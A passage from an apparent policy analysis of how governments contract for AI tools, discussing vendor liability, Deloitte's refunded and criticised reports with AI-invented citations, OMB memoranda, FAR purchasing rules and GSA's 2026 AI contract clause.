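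The refund claim fails because the economist could have caught the error in ten minutes. A defect that a reasonable inspection would have found isn't latent, so an agency is most likely to lose its money over the errors that were easiest to catch. If the model had instead overlooked a better survey that only a specialist would know about, the agency would have a stronger claim in principle, but it would struggle to prove that the omission broke the contract.

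The fraud claim might still succeed. The software company's customers may well have agreed to a warning like Anthropic's, that nobody should rely on factual output without checking it. A lawyer could argue that the firm was reckless if it accepted such a warning and pasted in the number without checking it, so the disclaimer that protects the developer would be evidence against the firm. I wouldn't expect this to succeed over one misread row with a real citation, but it might if the firm had done the same with dozens of figures and had promised in its contract to verify them.

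Even a complete win would recover little compared with the harm. If the report was worthless, triple damages would be $900,000, plus penalties. Sensors cost employers $150 million a year, and employers would receive none of the $900,000. The firm could recover at most 4% of its fee from the developer.

### Should the vendor's liability be limited?

The best argument for limits on liability is the gap between the contract price and the possible loss. A company that sells an assistant for $12,000 a year can't insure against a $150 million mistake in every customer's work. If it had to, it would charge far more or refuse to sell to the government. The federal government is a big customer, but these companies would give up its business if the terms were bad enough, and smaller vendors would leave first.

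Developers also don't control how customers use an answer. The same injury rate might go into a student's essay or a federal rule, and only the customer knows which. The customer chooses the question and can check the answer against the source. If developers had to pay when analysts failed to check, analysts would have less reason to do it. Commercial customers accept the same terms, and the liability cap usually protects the buyer as well as the seller.

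That argument covers errors the customer could have caught, but it is much weaker for problems only the developer can see, such as the weakness with scanned tables, because a customer can't weigh a risk it hasn't been told about. A developer that can lose at most one year's subscription has little financial reason to warn customers. When the price is a promotional $1, the cap doesn't reflect any estimate of risk.

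Developers have also shown that they can take on larger risks when they choose to. Anthropic promises to defend customers against intellectual property claims and exempts that promise from its cap on liability. A defender of the current terms would answer that copyright claims often arise from the training data, which the developer selects, while accuracy depends heavily on how the customer uses the model.

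I find that answer fair, but it justifies less protection than these contracts give the developer. If liability should follow control, a developer should be liable for weaknesses it knew about and didn't disclose, and for changing a model without notice. The cap on that liability would not fall because the customer paid a promotional price. The developer would still owe nothing for an ordinary wrong answer that the customer could have checked. These changes wouldn't help the employers who bought the sensors, because they have no claim under any version of the contract.

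## What happened when consultants' reports contained invented sources?

The best evidence on what a government can recover for a bad report comes from disputes that never reached a court. Two involve Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms. In 2025, readers found references to nonexistent research in a review that Deloitte's Australian firm had written for the federal employment department. Readers then found such references in a staffing plan that its Canadian firm had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The two firms are separate companies, each liable only for its own work.

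### The Australian welfare review

The Targeted Compliance Framework is Australia's rules and software for penalising people on unemployment benefits who miss obligations such as applying for jobs. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 (US$290,000) to check the system. The firm examined it against operational policy, business rules and IT, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The subject was sensitive because an earlier automated scheme, robodebt, had claimed unlawful debts from welfare recipients.

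Three days before Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sent the firm a list of faults in the draft, including nine broken links and three page-numbering problems. Emails that DEWR (2025) later released show that this check missed the worst errors, the invented books, because they had no links to break.

Seven weeks after Deloitte delivered the report, a welfare academic took the problem to the Australian Financial Review. The newspaper's reporter alerted the department to two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that also seemed not to exist, and an article by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title. Five days later the reporter had found more errors. Deloitte had misspelled a federal judge's name and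 attributed a quote from the judge to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a robodebt court order that has no such paragraphs. In three places, its citation for the case led to an unrelated migration dispute.

Deloitte's explanation changed as the newspaper found more errors. On 22 August the firm assured the department that the mistakes were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only", although the invented quotation was in the main text. On 2 September it wrote to the finance department, which runs the government's panel of approved consultants, and admitted that staff had used generative AI for two "publishing related tasks", shortening a summary of the robodebt case and completing citations to match a style guide. According to the letter, which the Department of Finance (2025) released, the tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and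 GPT-4o models. Staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

The employment department had approved a different use of AI. After Deloitte submitted a proposal that set out the risks, the department let the firm analyse computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool on the department's account. Deloitte told the finance department that the employment department also knew what had caused the citation errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied in a letter that the firm had "at no point" mentioned AI as the cause (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). Deloitte later corrected its claim.

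The department posted a new version of the report on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes had been deleted. Deloitte had also added a disclosure about AI, but according to its own list of changes, this covered the agreed use on computer code. Someone who read only the corrected report would therefore have learned about the approved tool but not the ones that had probably produced the errors.

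Rishniw also demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the total. Her grounds were that the payment had depended on a final report that met professional standards and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the money.

The order for this job is not among the letters that the two departments released, so its terms on AI, if it had any, are not public. The government's model AI clauses were optional at the time, according to Oberon Review. Rishniw relied on Deloitte's internal policy rather than a contract term, which suggests that the contract did not clearly forbid what the staff had done. The panel's standard agreement measures consultants on the quality of their documentation. The department paid the fee in instalments, so it could ask for a specific sum back.

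### The Newfoundland and Labrador hiring plan

The province hired Deloitte in March 2023 to plan how it would recruit and keep health workers. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023) valued the contract at C$1.1 million, but the cost reached nearly C$1.6 million. The province published the 526-page plan in May 2025. Deloitte wrote it to guide ten years of hiring, according to CTV News.

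On 22 November the local news site The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the papers Deloitte cited did not exist or appeared not to. Deloitte had cited one for the claim that retention incentives cost less than recruiting and training new staff. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor listed as a co-author, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one. Deloitte had cited another for the claim that local recruitment is usually the cheapest strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, listed as one of its authors, said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named on it. For a third paper, on stress among respiratory therapists, Deloitte linked to a real article on another subject.

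Deloitte answered a few days later in an unsigned statement. It said AI had not written the report but that staff had "selectively used" it "to support a small number of research citations". The firm did not name the tool or answer when The Canadian Press asked what the phrase meant. The health department told VOCM, a local broadcaster, that Deloitte would review every citation and report back.

Premier Tony Wakeham called the mistakes unacceptable and said he would discuss with his staff whether to ask for money back, according to paNOW's *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025). The Independent's 2026 follow-up mentions a refund only in the Australian case. None of the published accounts describes the contract's terms on AI, review or repayment. The province asked for bids in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so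 the original terms are unlikely to have covered the use of such tools.

A resident, Chris Bruce, then complained to the province's accounting regulator, which opened an investigation. The regulator can caution the firm, restrict or suspend its licence, or send the case to a disciplinary panel, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. An official who signs a rule has no such licence.

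### Who explained, who paid and who did the repairs

| | Australia | Newfoundland and Labrador |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the errors | An academic and a newspaper | A local news site |
| Who explained them | Deloitte, in letters and an apology; the department's head, before the Senate | Deloitte, in an unsigned statement |
| Who was penalised | Deloitte lost 22% of its fee; a partner was leaving and some staff faced discipline | No penalty on record; the regulator is investigating |
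| Who corrected the report | Deloitte | Deloitte undertook to |

In both cases outsiders caught what the firm and its client had missed. The outsiders had an advantage because Burton Crawford and MacLeod knew what they had written and could settle the question with one email, but the buyers could have emailed them too. None of the coverage mentions any consequence for the officials who accepted the reports.

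Checking every reference is also difficult. After the story broke, employment department staff went through the Australian report's footnotes and marked each reference as accurate or in need of review. Two footnotes they marked as accurate cite the same 2017 paper on Dutch social assistance, one as a book chapter and the other as a journal article, so at least one is almost certainly wrong.

Australia got a much fuller explanation, largely because its parliament and its freedom-of-information law forced one. Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter on 14 October and conceded that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The department's head gave the letter to senators. In December officials told the Senate that the finance department had written to every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the firm's work. Officials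 could seek more money from Deloitte if it was found to have breached the government's supplier code of conduct, according to an Australian Financial Review article reproduced in amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

Suspension from the consulting panel was probably a greater threat to Deloitte than the refund. Most federal departments must buy management consulting through the panel, and a firm that the finance department suspends cannot receive new orders. In August 2024 the department suspended McNair yellowSquares, a market research company, for a year. In December 2025 it was reviewing Deloitte's place as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) lists Deloitte contracts of about A$7.5 million each with the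 defence and education departments in the second half of 2025. Losing one such contract would cost the firm far more than the A$97,587 it repaid.

### Did the findings survive?

Both firms said the errors did not change their conclusions. Deloitte Australia wrote that its corrections "do not impact, affect or change the findings and recommendations", and the employment department also said the recommendations were unchanged. Deloitte Canada said it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who had pointed out the errors in the Australian report, argued that nobody could trust recommendations produced this way.

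Deloitte has a reasonable case that the core of the Australian report still stands. Its main task was to compare software with legislation, and many of the footnotes refer to interviews and department documents. An invented law book cited elsewhere in the report doesn't change whether the code departs from the statute.

The firm's position is weaker on the passages that relied on legal scholarship, as its own corrections show. It replaced six citations to specific pages of one of the invented Burton Crawford books with a single real chapter and no page numbers. Burton Crawford co-wrote the chapter, and its publisher and year match those given for the invented book, so a model may have garbled a genuine reference. The Adams correction is harder to explain that way, because Deloitte replaced an invented article on lessons from the social security system with a real one about the structure of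 the information commissioner's office. Somebody seems to have searched for a source after the sentence was written.

In Newfoundland, the invented papers supported financial claims, which are central to a hiring plan. Those claims may still be true, but if nobody did the study that supposedly measured the savings, Deloitte needs another source for them, and it didn't give one in its public statements. Bruce similarly argued in his complaint that researchers should start from the literature and then draw conclusions.

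A partial refund does very little for decisions that already rest on such a report. Deloitte's Australian refund equalled the last instalment, so its size depended on the payment schedule, not on how much of the advice was unsound. The Australian Greens argued in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* that the firm got off lightly. A full refund would have been a stronger deterrent, but it would have included payment for the code analysis, which nobody has shown to be wrong. It also wouldn't have helped officials identify which recommendations to reconsider.

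Officials need a list of the statements that lost their supporting sources. Rishniw had asked for a publishable statement of the corrections and of how Deloitte had verified its sources. The firm sent a letter describing the edits in three general categories. The letter followed a review that Deloitte called independent, although its own chief risk officer had directed it. The firm emailed the marked-up versions separately, under the subject line "Not for distribution". Anyone else who had relied on the July version had to compare it with the corrected version line by line.

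### What consultants must now disclose

Australia changed its standard documents for hiring consultants in late 2025. An agency that asks for quotes must now say whether it consents to the use of AI. If it does, bidders must state which systems they will use, for what and to what extent, and how they will handle the data. According to the Department of Finance, the resulting contract allows the firm to use only systems the agency has approved, and requires it to check their output and keep detailed records of their use. Under the department's *APS AI Plan* (2026), standard contracts would also make consultants fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used generative AI, by the end of March 2026.

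Under these terms, Deloitte's use of MyAssist on the citations would have breached the contract unless the department had approved it. Rishniw could then have relied on the contract instead of the firm's internal policy. The records might also have shown which passages a model had worked on, though the finance department's summary of the clauses mentions keeping the records but not handing them over.

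The rules still depend on the firm to declare how its staff use AI. In 2025, Deloitte already had a policy of telling clients when it used AI, but its staff didn't follow it. An agency can refuse consent to AI use, but the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

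Canada's federal procurement department responded to the false citations by requiring suppliers to identify any use of AI in advance. In Newfoundland and Labrador, Wakeham told a minister to write guidelines, and the province's procurement agency began reviewing how employees and consultants use AI. The provincial government did not answer when The Independent later asked about progress on the guidelines.

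Robert Shepherd, who studies public management at Carleton University in Ottawa, wants governments to fact-check consultants' reports themselves and to make firms prove they did the research. This would take staff time, which agencies often lack when they hire consultants. The new Australian terms leave the checking to the firm, whose own review let the invented sources through in 2025.

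## What do federal purchasing rules require of agencies that buy AI?

Federal agencies buy AI under a purchasing regulation written for ordinary goods and services, plus three White House memoranda on AI that bind agencies but not the companies they buy from. The US has no government-wide equivalent of Australia's new consulting terms. Under an executive order of September 2026, agencies may write "super intelligence" where older documents say AI, though the legal definition hasn't changed.

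### Buying off the shelf or negotiating

Part 12 of the FAR covers commercial products and services, roughly those that companies already sell to other customers. Part 15 covers negotiated contracts, in which an agency publishes its requirements, evaluates full proposals, and can bargain with bidders over price and terms before it picks one.

In the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, Congress told agencies to buy commercial items where they can. According to Ward & Berry's *FAR Part 12*, the premise is that a fully negotiated purchase does more harm than good when the product is already on the market. Congress also hoped to attract companies that had stayed away because the government insisted on terms no other customer asked for.

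An agency that buys commercial software takes the licence that the public gets, as long as the licence is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets the government's needs. The agency generally can't require the seller to hand over technical information that other customers don't receive. When an agency buys a commercial service, it relies on the firm to do all necessary inspection and testing before delivery. If the baler report was a commercial service, the economist could still inspect it before accepting it, but under the regulation, the firm is expected to have already done the main check.

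The FAR overhaul has kept these principles but changed the procedure. In June 2026, the FAR Council proposed the first four of 12 permanent rules, and these four cover 20 parts of the regulation, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). OMB (2026) described them as the first of three releases. The older version of *Part 12* (2026) remains codified, so contracting officers have to distinguish between two texts.

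Under the replacement text in the *FAR Overhaul*, an agency buying a commercial product worth up to $9 million asks for quotations and issues a purchase order. The contracting officer doesn't need to have an evaluation plan or score the quotations. For larger purchases, the agency combines the Part 12 rules with the procedures of Part 15 or with sealed bids.

The new text also directs agencies to look first to existing governmentwide contracts, such as GSA's schedule. The older regulation only encouraged this. An agency that wants an AI assistant will therefore often start from terms GSA has already settled with the seller, which can now include the GSA AI clause.

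### Three memoranda on AI

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, a Biden administration memorandum that had directed agencies to obtain transparency documents from vendors for AI used in certain circumstances. In December 2025, OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, on large language models.

| Subject | M-25-21 (use) | M-25-22 (buying) | M-26-04 (language models) |
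|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before deployment, for high-impact uses | Before purchase where practicable, and regularly afterwards | Agency may ask for the vendor's own results |
| Monitoring | Periodic human review of high-impact uses | Contract must let the agency evaluate the system | A channel for users to report bad outputs |
| Documentation | Impact assessment for high-impact uses | Contract must describe how the vendor tests | Usage policy, model card or similar, user guides |
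| Vendor lock-in | Advice only | Required contract terms | Nothing |
| Named officials | Chief AI officer, and whoever accepts the risk of a high-impact use | A team from several offices | Nobody |

Vendor lock-in means depending on a seller so heavily that switching to another becomes too expensive. An agency that can't afford to leave has little leverage when it asks the vendor to correct an error. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) suggests several protections, such as the right to move data and models to another vendor, transparent pricing, and rights to any code written under the contract.

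The testing terms in M-25-22 are its most useful part for catching wrong numbers. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every quarter or twice a year. For its own evaluations, the agency must choose data that resembles the real work and that the vendor can't see. The vendor must give the agency the access and time to do this. An agency that tested an assistant on 200 scanned survey tables would probably have found the baler model's weakness, regardless of what the developer disclosed.

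Other useful terms are optional. OMB encourages agencies to make a vendor meet performance standards before it releases a new version, and to require a return to the old version if the new one falls short. It asks them only to consider requiring notice of new AI features. A contract must let an agency disclose test results "internally," but OMB does not prohibit terms that bar the agency from publishing them. If an agency relied on those results to defend a rule, such a term might make it hard to put them in the administrative record.

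M-25-22 also has gaps in its coverage. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text, unless people use the product mainly for its AI. It also excludes AI that contractors use incidentally, but OMB recognised the risk and requires agencies to determine whether any circumstances justify making bidders disclose their use of AI. An agency can therefore require disclosure from a consulting firm, but it must decide to do so before it asks for bids.

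OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements a July 2025 executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the memo, a language model that an agency buys must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, guides for users, and a way to send feedback. Big developers already publish most of this.

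An agency can ask for more if it thinks its planned use needs it, including what the developer did to improve factual accuracy, the system prompts, and any changes a reseller made to the model. These optional disclosures would have covered both hidden problems in the baler case, the weakness with tables and the instruction to leave out caveats. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

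Lawfare criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". The first objection is fair, although agencies can still run their own tests under M-25-22. The second is somewhat overstated, because agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. A long contract with no option coming up could still go without the new terms for years.

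### Is a drafted cost-benefit analysis "high-impact"?

OMB applies its strictest safeguards to high-impact AI, which it defines in M-25-21. A use is high-impact if the model's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of several listed interests, including civil rights, access to government programmes, critical infrastructure, and human health and safety.

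The baler rule easily meets the part about effects, because it binds employers and determines whether people who work near dangerous machines get protection. An analysis for a rule on the format of company accounts would probably fall outside the definition, even if its numbers were badly wrong, because purely financial effects on businesses aren't on the list.

Whether the model's output is a principal basis for the rule is harder to settle. OMB lists 15 kinds of use it presumes are high-impact, from medical devices to decisions on benefits, and writing regulatory analysis isn't among them, so the agency makes the judgement itself. It must explain its reasoning in writing to its chief AI officer only when it decides that a listed use is not high-impact. Officials could argue that a rule is based on the statute, the evidence and the public comments, and that a model's draft is only an input.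 The EPA gave much the same reason for its regional pilot.

The best official guidance on this point is about hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which OPM, the government's personnel office, wrote in consultation with OMB, applies a "functional, not formal" test for whether a use of AI is high-impact. If an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting an AI draft, the official's own judgement justifies the result, and the use is generally not high-impact. If the official adopts the draft "without substantive, documented review," the draft itself supplies the justification, and the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

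OPM's reading doesn't bind agencies that write rules, but its reasoning applies well to them. The agency economist never opened the survey, and the baler rule's benefits exceeded its costs only because of the figure the model returned. By that reasoning, the model's output was a principal basis for a safety rule, so the safeguards should have applied. If the economist had opened the survey and noted the page and row, the use would not have been high-impact, and the error would not have reached the rule.

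M-25-21 probably applies to a model run by an analyst at a consulting firm just as it would to one run by agency staff. The memorandum covers AI used "by or on behalf of" agencies, and its exclusions don't mention a contractor's incidental use, according to AGORA's plain-text copy, *Memo 25-21* (2025). But an agency can't apply safeguards if it doesn't know the firm used the model.

A bigger problem is that an agency must test a high-impact tool before deploying it, but whether drafting counts as high-impact depends on how carefully people review the drafts later. An agency that expects careful review will put the tool in the lower category and skip the safeguards. If a 30-day deadline then leads reviewers to sign drafts without checking them, the use has become high-impact but nobody has reclassified it. OMB warns that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight. Agencies could avoid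 the problem by asking, before deployment, what would happen if nobody caught a mistake.

Where the safeguards apply, they are substantial. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place or stop using the tool. The agency has to:

- test the tool before deployment, by sending it questions and studying the answers if the vendor won't open up the model;
- write an impact assessment, have someone inside the agency who did not develop the tool review it, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk;
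- monitor the tool, train the people who use it, and provide for human oversight.

Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from these safeguards, and a chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if it would raise the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer can't delegate that decision. Even so, the safeguards would have given the baler agency a named official who had accepted the risk of the tool. It had no such official when the manufacturer found the error.

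The classification also affects what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify in general terms that they use off-the-shelf AI instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. A commercial chatbot that helps draft safety rules may therefore have no entry of its own in an agency's inventory.

### How a memorandum reaches a vendor

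OMB addresses its memoranda to agency heads, and a vendor owes the government only what its contract and the law require. If a contracting officer leaves out the testing terms in M-25-22, the agency has not followed White House policy, but the vendor can refuse a test without breaching its contract.

Under G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States (1963), courts sometimes read a missing clause into a government contract when a regulation with the force of law makes that clause mandatory. This doctrine almost certainly doesn't cover a memorandum that tells agencies which subjects to address but leaves the wording to them.

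In May 2026 the Energy Department told its contracting officers to insert a clause on unbiased AI into covered contracts, as OMB wants agencies to do. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires the contractor to warrant that it used reasonable processes to promote factual output, document known weaknesses, and give advance written notice of changes likely to affect accuracy. The contractor must also fix repeated inaccuracies free of charge and let the government log its interactions with the system. If the contractor breaches the clause and doesn't fix the breach by a deadline, the department can withhold payment. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier.

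The software company in the baler example would have had to document the problem with scanned tables, at least if it knew about it. But the department's instructions apply only where AI is a "predominant function" of what the department is buying. A consulting firm that sells a cost-benefit analysis would say that its product is economic analysis, so the instructions don't apply. For now, the instructions also exclude the contracts under which companies run the department's national laboratories.

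Even a well-drafted clause may not get information from the developer. OMB concedes in M-26-04 that when an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate through the reseller. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. If it expires, clauses in signed contracts would remain in effect, but agencies would no longer have to put them in new ones.

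These requirements are spread across several sources. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors have trouble working out how the AI guidance fits with the FAR, especially at what stage of a purchase to assess risks. A rule in the FAR would reduce this problem, because the same clause would appear in contracts across the government. GSA's clause binds contractors directly, but only on contracts that GSA's rules cover.

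In late October 2026, industry representatives and legal experts urged the FAR Council to set standards for AI (Federal News Network, *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI*, 2026). The article highlighted the lack of any acquisition rule on how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. Standards for bid evaluation would help losing bidders, but they wouldn't establish what a vendor owes an agency whose cost-benefit analysis contains a wrong number.

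### Is Part 12 the obstacle?

James Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, and Arvind Salem, a Stanford student, think that more memoranda and clauses won't solve the problem. Their June 2026 article in Notice & Comment starts from the State Farm rule that agencies may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of text, some of it racist or sexist. If a model gives weight to an improper factor, an agency that adopts its answer unknowingly does the same. Goodwin and Salem conclude that agencies and courts need at least information on how the model was trained.

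They argue that Part 12 can't secure this information. A seller of commercial software need not give the government more than it gives other customers, so an agency can't compel it to disclose training data, model weights or audit logs. They say adding AI requirements to a Part 12 purchase wouldn't fix this underlying problem. They recommend that agencies use Part 15 when AI supports decisions subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, because it gives agencies the most freedom to negotiate terms on training and auditing, and keep Part 12 for routine purchases.

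Part 12 is more flexible than Goodwin and Salem suggest, though they are right that it puts the agency in a weak position. Agencies do not have to buy commercial products that do not meet their needs, or accept a customary licence to the extent that it does not meet them. An agency that can show it needs test access and records of its own sessions can make them requirements. As Goodwin and Salem acknowledge, it can also obtain extra rights in the software if the seller agrees.

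Part 15 doesn't compel disclosure either, since no company has to bid. Agencies already use its procedures together with Part 12 for commercial purchases above $9 million, and Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 12 Crosswalk*, a side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the old version also combined the two. Part 15 governs how an agency chooses among offers, while Part 12 limits what it can demand of a commercial product, even after a long negotiation. To avoid that limit, the agency would have to order something that isn't a commercial product, such as a tool built to its own specification.

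Training data also may not be the right thing to ask for. A reviewer couldn't tell from a list of a model's sources that the model had read the wrong row of a table, and would learn little about why it recommended deleting a particular housing rule. The reviewer would learn much more from the prompts, the answers, the model version and the results of tests on similar work. Business versions of AI assistants commonly let customers keep records of their own sessions, so an agency can often get these within Part 12.

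Agencies can require disclosure even more easily when they buy a consulting firm's report. The restrictions on software licences don't stop an agency from making the firm supply the source of every figure and the prompts used for any figure that a model produced, because those are part of the analysis that the agency is paying for.

Goodwin and Salem's argument is much stronger for a tool like SweetREX, where thousands of recommendations depend on one set of instructions. An agency needs to study such a system closely, so a purpose-built contract is worth waiting for.

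The main drawback of Goodwin and Salem's proposal is delay, which they accept. Negotiated purchases can take many months, while an order from GSA's schedule takes a few weeks or less. Facchini found that providers can retire a model within a year, so an agency could spend most of that time negotiating disclosures about a model that was about to be retired. The terms would also have to cover every later version, which would make the negotiation harder. Goodwin and Salem suggest streamlining Part 15 for AI but don't say which steps they would cut.

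Industry objects that special terms drive sellers away, a concern that was part of the reasoning behind the 1994 law. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to GSA's revised AI clause over the summer. Their complaints included the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source models. In October, Ross Nodurft urged companies to help rewrite the FAR and presented the overhaul as a chance for agencies to get new technology more efficiently (FedScoop, *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology*, 2026).

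Companies commenting on a draft clause have a strong incentive to say they will stop selling to the government, so their comments are weak evidence that they would. Leading developers offered their assistants to agencies for a dollar or less, which suggests that they strongly want the government's business. The threat is more credible from smaller firms, which can't spread the cost of a lawyer and a compliance team over many contracts, and from developers who sell only through resellers and have never signed a contract with the government.

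The cost to sellers also depends on which terms an agency requests. Once a vendor has built the features for keeping session records and allowing tests, it can offer them to every agency at little extra cost. Vendors will resist disclosing training data the most, because it could expose trade secrets and invite copyright suits. For most regulatory analysis, that disclosure would also be the least useful to a reviewer.

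## What can the government inspect under the 2026 GSA clause?

The GSA AI clause turns part of the White House guidance into contractual duties for vendors. An agency that buys an AI assistant through GSA can test the product and get a summary of the steps the system recorded, and the vendor must warn the agency about changes that make the product worse. If the agency buys a report from a consulting firm whose analysts used the same assistant, it normally gets none of these rights.

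### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA published the first version of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March with a routine update to its schedule of approved vendors. It banned foreign AI systems and gave agencies a licence to use a product for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred products from refusing government requests because of their makers' policies. Industry criticised the draft at once (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Within three weeks GSA had put the clause off to a later update and extended the comment period (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

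GSA published a redraft on 17 June. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) gives the complexity of the subject as the reason for another round of comments. The redraft narrowed the licence to the purposes of the contract and replaced the ban on foreign systems with a duty to "maximize" the use of American ones. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer.

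GSA released the final text on 28 September as a class deviation. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October, and it remains policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into regulation after another comment period.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
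| When it applies | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | A language model will process government data, with two exceptions | The agency is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes in or comes out |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system is truthful | Model developed and monitored under principles that include truthfulness | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy |
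| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate clauses for four roles, including the model developer | Clause passes to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | Capped, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25% of the order |

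The clause does not automatically apply to products that agencies already use. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers decide whether to add new terms to existing contracts, but they must give the contractor something in return. GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts in an update on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency that bought an AI assistant before then would have to check whether its vendor's contract now contains the clause.

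The deviation also governs only GSA's own contracting. An agency that negotiates a separate contract with a developer can copy the terms but doesn't get them by default.

### Does the clause reach a consulting firm's own model?

GSA wrote the June draft for several of its government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. They include OASIS+, through which agencies buy professional services, so the clause could appear in a contract for economic analysis. But Wiley's lawyers describe the clause as "self-deleting". By its own terms, it does not apply if the contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems, even if the contract includes it.

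Will describes two limits on this exclusion. It applies only if the contractor does not deliver the tool to the government or let the government use it. A contracting officer can also identify an internal use that the clause will cover despite the exclusion.

The invented consulting firm falls outside the clause because its analyst used the firm's own subscription and nobody at the agency could log in. The agency would have had no right under the clause to test the assistant or to learn that its developer knew of a weakness with scanned tables. The result would probably be the same if the agency had given the firm confidential accident reports to analyse, because the exclusion for internal systems seems to apply whatever data the firm puts in. An agency lawyer could still argue that the point of the clause is to protect government data.

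The firm would come under the clause if it also delivered a chatbot that agency staff could question about the analysis. The contracting officer could name the firm's internal assistant as covered before the firm started work. The agency could instead require the firm's analysts to use an assistant that the agency has bought, as the Australian employment department did for Deloitte's code analysis. The vendor of that assistant would then owe the agency the duties in the clause.

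GSA's March draft came closer to covering the firm. It required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of award, every AI system used in performing the contract, and made them responsible for another company's system whether they were "providing or using" it. However, GSA meant the draft only for contracts for AI capabilities and didn't define that term. A consulting firm would have argued that a contract for a baler study didn't qualify.

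The June draft applied whenever a language model would process government data, unless the model was "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured". That would have left it arguable whether the clause covered a firm whose model did most of an analysis. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell through GSA, warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contracting officers would apply the clause to any employee who drafted or summarised with a commercial chatbot. It asked for a clear exclusion for tools used to produce professional services, and GSA granted most of that request.

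The association had a good argument about most of the clause. It would be excessive to make a firm grant the government a licence to its assistant, or renegotiate its agreement with the developer, because an analyst used the assistant to shorten a paragraph. But that reasoning doesn't apply to disclosure, which would take the firm a few lines per contract and help the agency see which reports need closer checking. GSA could have kept the disclosure duty for internal use and dropped the rest. Without it, agencies that buy analysis from consultants have to write their own disclosure terms.

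### Testing the assistant

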